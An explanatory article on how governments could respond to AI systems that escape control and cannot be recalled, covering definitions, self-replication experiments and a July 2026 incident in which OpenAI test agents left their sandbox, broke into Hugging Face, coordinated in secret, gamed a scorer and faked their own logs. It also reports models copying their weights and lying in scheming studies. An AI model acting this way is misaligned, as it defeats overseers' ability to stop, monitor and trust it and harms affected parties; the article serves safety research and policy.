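# Emergency government response to uncontrolled AI systems that cannot easily be recalled

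## What does it mean for an AI system to be out of control and hard to recall?

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about this in the early decades of computing, before any machine could cause it. Companies now run AI systems that write and execute code, use the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. If such a system began to do serious harm that nobody had asked for, its developer would be the obvious party to switch it off. The hard case for a government is when the developer can't, because copies are running on machines that belong to somebody else or that nobody has found.

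Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the scenarios as only weakly plausible but still argues for continued monitoring. An emergency can be worth planning for even if it is unlikely, just as a town with few fires keeps a fire engine. Yet most research deals with prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that little of it covers what to do after control is lost.

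### Two definitions and the gap between them

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can do many kinds of task.

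*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The RAND and international definitions sound alike, but they can classify the same event differently. Suppose an AI system at an electricity company evades its monitoring and starts disconnecting parts of the grid, and an engineer cuts it off an hour later. RAND's definition plausibly covers this: oversight failed, and the consequences were unintended and could have been catastrophic. The international definition doesn't, because somebody regained control easily. This stricter definition is harder for an official to use when deciding whether to declare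 an emergency. In the first hour nobody knows how hard it will be to regain control, so a firm answer may come only in hindsight. RAND's definition gives an answer sooner, but it also covers events that a company could end by itself.

The glossary of the international report uses an intermediate wording, describing systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase. An official could at least try to apply that test during the event.

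Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definitions differ on how intelligent the system must be, whether people must lose control or only oversight, and whether they can regain it. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a very broad definition. One clause covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, includes a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms.

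They propose their own scale with three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They separate deviation from bounded loss of control using the level of economic damage at which US agencies classify an event as national-level. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on the scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, which makes the two axes less independent than they look. They say the boundaries are inexact.

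Emergency response applies mostly to the bounded middle category. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion by separating the two cases in the international definition, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a response plan for the first case, but no response plan would help in the second, so the only useful work there is prevention beforehand. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

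### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. That person is in control of the system, and the police can look for them. In a loss of control, there is no such person to find, or finding them doesn't help.

The boundary between misuse and loss of control is blurry, though, because people can cause loss of control deliberately. Someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, and Bengio and colleagues list possible motives that include malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a system. The Singapore Consensus likewise warns that loss of control could follow from people's deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. After the release, the person responsible may have no more power to stop the system than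 anyone else. How the event started will matter in court, but a response team needs to know whether anyone can stop the system now.

Ordinary malfunctions are far more common than loss of control. In July 2026, RAND gave examples of agents that wiped companies' codebases, AI systems that made false accusations against people, and chatbots that gave harmful advice. An agent that deletes a company's code does damage, but the company can stop the agent and restore a backup.

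Researchers disagree about whether a malfunction counts as loss of control when the system isn't working against its overseers. Bengio and colleagues mostly assume it doesn't. Their scenarios feature systems that undermine oversight, often because of misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. They set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Stix and colleagues think a "pure malfunction", with no misalignment behind it, could also be enough. Gruetzemacher also counts accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems competing for energy or financial liquidity faster than people can intervene, and separates it from adversarial loss of control. An automatic circuit breaker, a stop that triggers at a preset limit, suits accidents well because they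 tend to end when something breaks the connection between the systems, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever the responders do.

### Weights, inference and agents

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the model's outputs are good, and the result is stored as a file. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

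Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions, needs far less computing power than training. Anyone who has the model file can load it onto their own computers or a rented cloud account and use it without repeating the training. A model can therefore run at many more sites than could have produced it. Very few organisations can assemble 100,000 chips for a training run, but a great many own or can rent a server large enough for inference. The biggest models need several specialised chips working together, which rules out the average laptop.

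A file of model weights does nothing by itself. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, with extra software that lets it plan, use tools, create files, act on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. The same weights can run thousands of agents at once, so stopping one agent leaves the others running, and stopping all the agents at one site leaves the weights on the disk. Shutdown means stopping a running system in one or more places. Recall is much more demanding because it means withdrawing the model from everyone who runs it, so that no usable copy stays in service.

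### Why a car is easier to recall

A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes knows how many cars it built and can trace most of the owners through identification numbers and registration records. Some owners ignore the recall letter, but their cars are limited in number and eventually wear out. Drug recalls work similarly, using batch numbers, and any pills they miss eventually expire.

An AI model is harder to recall than a car because anyone who keeps a copy of the model file can easily make a thousand more overnight, each of which works as well as the original. Reaching 99% of recalled cars would be an excellent result, but the same rate might achieve very little for a dangerous model, because the remaining copies can be used to replace all the others.

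The EU Artificial Intelligence Act still uses the vocabulary of products. Its *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims at its "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". It defines withdrawal separately, as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Returning a file leaves the file where it was, so only the other two kinds of recall are effective for software. The definition also applies to systems that are available to "deployers", the organisations that use them, and it is hard to see how a thief's secret copy fits that description. A measure can also count as a recall without bringing anything back, because it only has to aim at these results.

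### Where the weights are

The simplest case is a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Users reach it through a website or a programming interface and never have a copy of the model file. The developer can change or stop the model for everybody at once, and a government has to deal with only one company. However, some developers rent their computing power, so a second company may own the machines. Developers also run agents inside their own networks, and these agents may have access to the tools that engineers would use to stop them. One company had to stop its own agents in July 2026. Still, as long as no copy of the model has left the servers, shutting it down completely also recalls it.

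Recalling a model is harder when another firm runs it. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of each developer's software in accounts owned by the Bedrock team, with one account per developer in every region where the service is available. Developers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a developer who wanted to stop the model there would have to ask Amazon.

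The same problem came up in a court case about military use of AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. In an April 2026 filing, the company told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The filing concerned classified military networks, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The government saw a risk that the company could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

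Anthropic had an interest in stressing how little control it had, because it had been accused of being a potential saboteur. Still, its account fits how Bedrock works, and an outside company would be especially unlikely to hold a remote off switch on a classified network. In such cases a shutdown order has to go to the operator, which here is the Pentagon, itself part of the government. At least the operators are few, and contracts identify them.

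The most difficult situation is one in which no contract controls the weights any longer. Developers sometimes cause this on purpose by publishing an open-weight model that anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can then roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make them install a fix. The problem affects capable models too, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

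Theft would put a closed model in the same position, except that the new holder would have a strong reason to hide. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but research cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and some of the necessary security improvements would likely take years. A system might also replicate autonomously, which means that it obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and keeps the copies running without human help. A government might then have no human holder to send an order to. Researchers have started to measure this ability in AI systems.

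A model can be impossible to recall and still be under control. People run open-weight models, which cannot be recalled, every day without any emergency because each copy has somebody in charge who can stop it. An emergency arises when nobody can direct a system or reach the machines it runs on.

### The stages of a response

Work on such emergencies borrows its stages from computer security. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery, which is close to the sequence the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends for cyber incidents. Detection means noticing signs that a system may be out of control, and verification means confirming that they are real. Containment stops the system from acting or spreading further by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and, in the extreme, electric power. Threat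 neutralisation removes the system or its ability to return. This must happen before anyone lifts the containment, because the system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the networks come back. Recovery repairs the damage, including any caused by containment, which could be enormous if power or communications were switched off. Detection and verification may go badly, since some incidents could move faster than people can decide, so Gruetzemacher wants containment and neutralisation to work even when those earlier stages have failed.

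## Can today's AI systems survive and spread without human help?

In laboratory tests published in 2026, AI agents broke into weakly protected computers and installed a working model on them, and in some cases the new copy went on to attack another machine. No published test has shown a system that can do this against ordinary defences, cover its own costs and survive a determined attempt to remove it. The worst case for recall, in which copies run on machines that nobody has found, is therefore still hypothetical, although researchers have demonstrated many of the steps that lead to it.

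### What a system would need

To replicate autonomously, an AI system needs a copy of a model's weights and a computer powerful enough to run the model, which it can rent or break into. Renting requires money and an account, and opening an account often requires an identity check. The system then has to install the weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and start the copy. Keeping the copy running involves paying bills, recovering when machines restart, and evading anyone searching for it.

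The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, turned these requirements into a benchmark called RepliBench, which Sid Black and colleagues published in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks test whether a model can obtain weights and computing power, copy itself onto that computing power and persist there. In some tasks the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks scores on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access.

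High scores on RepliBench can overstate a model's ability to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. But that measure counts a success if any of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds on one attempt in fifteen would score about 50%. Real replication also requires completing several steps in sequence. A model that completed each of four independent steps 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI concluded that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would also have to stay undetected.

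### Early claims that models had copied themselves

*Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, a 2025 paper by Xudong Pan and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replicated itself in 70% of attempts. As Air and colleagues point out, though, the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine. It didn't have to break in or rent anything, only complete a difficult software installation. That is a real part of the problem, but the test left out most of the obstacles an uncontrolled system would face.

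Other experiments tested whether a model would try to copy itself, rather than whether it could succeed. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research found in 2024 that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In one case the model lied to a user about it. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research organisation, puts the rate at 10% to 15% for the models most prone to such scheming, and describes critics' complaint that the experimenters framed the models' goals in a leading way. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues got higher rates the same year after training Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Both teams arranged circumstances in which copying would help the model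 reach its goals.

A 2025 study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues is harder to interpret. Over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and the service they were running came under pressure. But an engineer would also launch extra copies to keep an overloaded service running, so some of these models may only have been carrying out their assigned task.

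As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but that may change. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses work by the nonprofit evaluator METR, says a model might grab extra computing power because developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Escaping is a much bigger step than cheating on a test, but a system that treats limits as obstacles could copy itself to finish a task. A person could also tell a model to spread, as the researchers did in the main replication experiments of 2026.

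### Breaking in and copying

Air and her colleagues work at Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. As far as they know, theirs was the first experiment in which a model broke into a computer and then copied its own weights there. They instructed each agent only to break into a particular computer and install a complete, working model and its agent software. The target had one security flaw, which was easy to exploit. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The closed models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead.

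The table below shows the results. Some models often refused the task, and Air and colleagues exclude those runs from their headline rates. The last column shows the rates with those runs included.

| Model | Released | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
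| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | by May 2026 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | by May 2026 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | by May 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Most of the cells rest on only 30 to 60 runs, so small differences mean little. But the rise within the Claude family is too large to be chance, and nearly all of it came from the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but moved the weights across in fewer than a quarter of them. Opus 4.6 moved them every time it got control, and most of its copies worked. Copying was a weak point in AISI's 2025 results, but in these tests, on an easy target, it largely no longer was. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can do now. The refusals offer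 limited protection because rewording the task could get round them, and anyone with the weights of an open model can train it not to refuse.

In a separate demonstration, the team set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy attacked the third machine, and the copy on the third attacked the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy could have continued. But such chains are fragile. When the team measured each link separately with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, even with refusals excluded.

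The experiment left out much of what protects real computers. The targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection for their web applications, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also had the target's address, and every target had the expensive chips the model needed. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, long predate AI.

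A self-spreading AI agent can fairly be described as a worm with a planner, but the planner makes it harder to block. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks that defenders can block everywhere at once, while an agent can look for a different weakness on each machine. Real targets are also not always well protected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised real systems during tests that were accidentally connected to the internet.

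### Running on other people's hardware

A month after the Palisade results, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that devised a tailored attack for each machine it encountered. The worm ran an open-weight model on the machines it had taken over, so it needed no account with an AI company. A company's usual controls, such as refusing requests or limiting how many a customer can send, would therefore not affect it.

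The team, mostly from Toronto and Cambridge, ran the worm fifteen times for a week each on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of about 20 of them, and some lines of copies reached a seventh generation, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Machines with suitable chips could run the model for copies elsewhere, so a worm like this can also infect machines too weak to run the model themselves.

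The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the experiment is better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can avoid notice. Standard security measures, such as fixing known flaws, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen login details, still block the routes such a worm uses to spread.

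Both experiments relied on powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in October 2026 that they had run a model without them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they describe running a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a piece of it. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. A replicator this slow would be bad at hacking, but a TV box can stay plugged in for years without anyone checking what it runs.

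A second experiment placed a worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and tested whether different models could spread it to the rest. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models, the kind meant for such devices, managed many of the steps but couldn't yet complete the whole sequence. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small self-replicating models possible soon after. Small models already have some of the abilities they would need. One with 9 billion parameters got inference working on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up rose from 45% in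 the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the headline claim. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. According to Saxton, they call the results an upper bound because of the open access, and add, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Kurtzer's objection about the instruction to spread seems the weakest, since a criminal could give the same instruction. The lack of a password is a more serious objection. Some household devices are badly secured, but the test can't show how many are as open as the simulated machines, and that number largely determines how far such a worm would spread.

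### How large could a population of copies grow?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Since responders would have to disable every copy of such an agent, the outcome depends on how fast the copies multiply, how many suitable machines exist and how quickly people remove the copies they find.

A population of AI copies that rented its machines would need an income. Palisade's smaller models ran on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year for each copy running around the clock. A thousand copies would need $9 million to $18 million a year. They would have to earn this without alarming the banks and cloud providers they used, and AISI's simplified tasks don't show that they could.

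An AI system that spreads through hacked devices doesn't need money for computing, but it has to find vulnerable ones. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a replicator on household devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month, assuming nobody intervened and vulnerable devices were easy to find. To stop the growth, responders would have to remove about a fifth of all copies every day, counting those they hadn't yet located. This is much easier early on, because a fifth of 50 copies is 10 devices a day, while a fifth of a million is 200,000.

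Copying is faster on powerful servers, where each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues contrast this with the ten days companies typically needed to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report from the security firm Mandiant. The laboratory pace couldn't continue for ten days, because the supply of vulnerable servers with the right chips would run out long before then. A worm on household devices would have many more possible hosts but would be slower at everything. Neither experiment shows whether authorities could remove an established population. Nobody has measured how quickly a government could find and clean infected machines, many of them abroad, while the copies adapted to its efforts.

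### Which barriers still hold?

Identity checks and payment requirements can hold back an AI system that rents computers, but not one that steals them. Each new infection by a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built costs the attacker nothing. Strict checks at cloud companies would therefore block the easiest legal way to get good hardware, but they would not be a general defence.

Hardware is a stronger barrier for the most capable systems. Nolan reports that some of these are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, and they have to run in data centres, where developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. A closed model would also have to get its weights off the developer's servers before it could spread. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real security flaws and escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, but it did not transfer its weights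 in that incident.

Smaller models are making hardware less of a barrier. The two smaller Qwen models that succeeded in the Palisade tests are small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card, by a threshold that the research group Epoch AI uses. If open models stay only months behind closed ones, models that anyone can download will soon be able to do whatever closed models can do in a data centre.

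A closed model could also install an open-weight model elsewhere instead of copying its own weights, as Claude and GPT did in the Palisade tests. Switching off the closed model would leave those copies running. They would be less capable than the closed model but might still be able to spread.

Developers' safety policies now do less to prevent the release of models that can replicate autonomously. Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. A government therefore can't assume that a developer judged its model unable to replicate before selling it to the public.

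## What happened when a company had to stop its own agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. This was a relatively easy emergency to handle, because the models ran on OpenAI's own servers and nobody disputed the company's right to stop them. Even so, ten days passed between the first steps to stop the agents and the shutdown of the last known version of the model family.

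The incident probably counts as loss of control under RAND's definition but not under the stricter international one, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

### Warnings before the break-in

The most detailed record is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The table combines dates from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day.

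| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet |
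| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing its source |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies linked their investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

The June 27 alert was about unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI's report doesn't say why, but an alert about hacking may be easy to explain away during a hacking test.

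The agents' traffic crashed the service late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or its significance, although colleagues had seen it in late May and again on June 27. The company had repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and a day after the tests resumed, the agents were on the internet.

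### The delays

The agents had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, which was 22 days after the June 27 alert. OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended.

By then Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion on its side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system and said the model behind it was unknown. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the connection came to light on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

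The delay on July 19 was much shorter. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath their test environment. The alert came early enough that pausing the tests before investigating would have prevented this.

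In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement didn't mention the alerts in June and early July, so outsiders couldn't tell from it that the company had missed earlier chances to stop the activity.

### Containment from the victim's side

Hugging Face could not switch off the models, so it shut them out by closing the flaws they had used, revoking stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. In emergency response terms, this contained the threat but did not neutralise it, because the agents were still running at OpenAI, where they attacked its internal network from July 13 to 19.

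The responders at Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that also spread across simulated household devices in Anthropic's worm experiment, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own hardware before an incident, and this applies equally to a government response team.

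It's unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

### Shutting down the model

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and initially cut off all outbound network access for the test environment.

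Stopping the models took longer. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving that model's family had stopped, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference of the main model and the models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was still running on July 25 if all work had stopped two days earlier. On July 28, it told the public that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day, it shut down another version from the same family, which had handled little traffic and had only just been identified by staff.

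Developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, can run by itself, and researchers can train it further to make new variants. A "model" inside a laboratory may therefore be dozens of files that different teams keep in different places. To stop them all quickly, a company needs an up-to-date inventory that shows every checkpoint and variant, where the copies are, which jobs are running them and who can stop those jobs. OpenAI's inventory on July 23 was evidently incomplete. Versions with little traffic are especially easy to miss because they show up less in searches for unusual activity.

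The company was searching its own systems, and its staff had strong reasons to finish the search. A similar search would be harder for a model that other firms host, and could never be complete for an open-weight model. An official who hears that a developer has stopped everything should ask how the developer knows, and should expect the first answer to change.

OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The company argues that its public products have safeguards the test lacked. In experiments after the incident, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Sol in service, but it rests on OpenAI's own experiments.

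### Whether any weights left the company

OpenAI has not reported that any weights left its systems. The agents took credentials, source code and test data, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Copying their own weights would not have helped them do that. They ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models producing those commands apparently stayed on OpenAI's servers. This would explain why stopping the runs there was enough to stop the agents.

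The absence of a report that the weights left OpenAI's systems doesn't prove that they stayed there. METR's investigation stopped at July 13, before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so no independent investigator has published a check of the days when the risk to the weights may have been greatest. If the weights did stay there, the case is evidence about shutdown at a single known location. It doesn't show how a government could find copies on unknown machines or how hard it would be to stop a system that was trying to survive.

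### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

In June the test kept running because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules. A severe alert now pages responders at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alerts come from automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after detection. On July 19 the agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause after an hour would have come in time.

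The company is also building a tool to find and halt tests across all its systems by type of work, type of agent or task. It also plans to have tests end automatically if the people paged don't respond. It eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, in effect an internal circuit breaker. A revised response plan will specify which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The plan covers notifying affected parties but doesn't mention governments.

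OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It makes this claim with the benefit of hindsight. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had acted, and the staff who received the June 27 alert did not. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less useful. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

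Even a voluntary pause disrupted OpenAI's work. The company paused some training for two weeks, its first pause over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident and also cited Astra's hacking abilities. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

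### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, often after reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs, so stopping the coordinator alone would probably not have ended the attack.

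The agents had also practised falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones. Emergency responders would normally rely on such records to work out what a system had done.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Responders in a real emergency might face the same choice between an unreliable AI analyst and an investigation that takes too long.

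The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the dates of the shutdown rest on the company's account, except for whatever CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged, could validate. The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they wrote that the report discloses any redaction important to their conclusions. Nolan quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. METR acknowledged that, while drafting the report, its staff worried that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It has since called for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

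### The part governments played

No published account describes a government helping to stop the agents. *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Hugging Face called the FBI before learning from OpenAI who was responsible. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. Even if it had, the complaint concerned an unknown attacker and would not have identified the company the FBI needed to contact.

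The White House became involved after OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. On July 23, an official said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The same day, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal officials order shutdowns.

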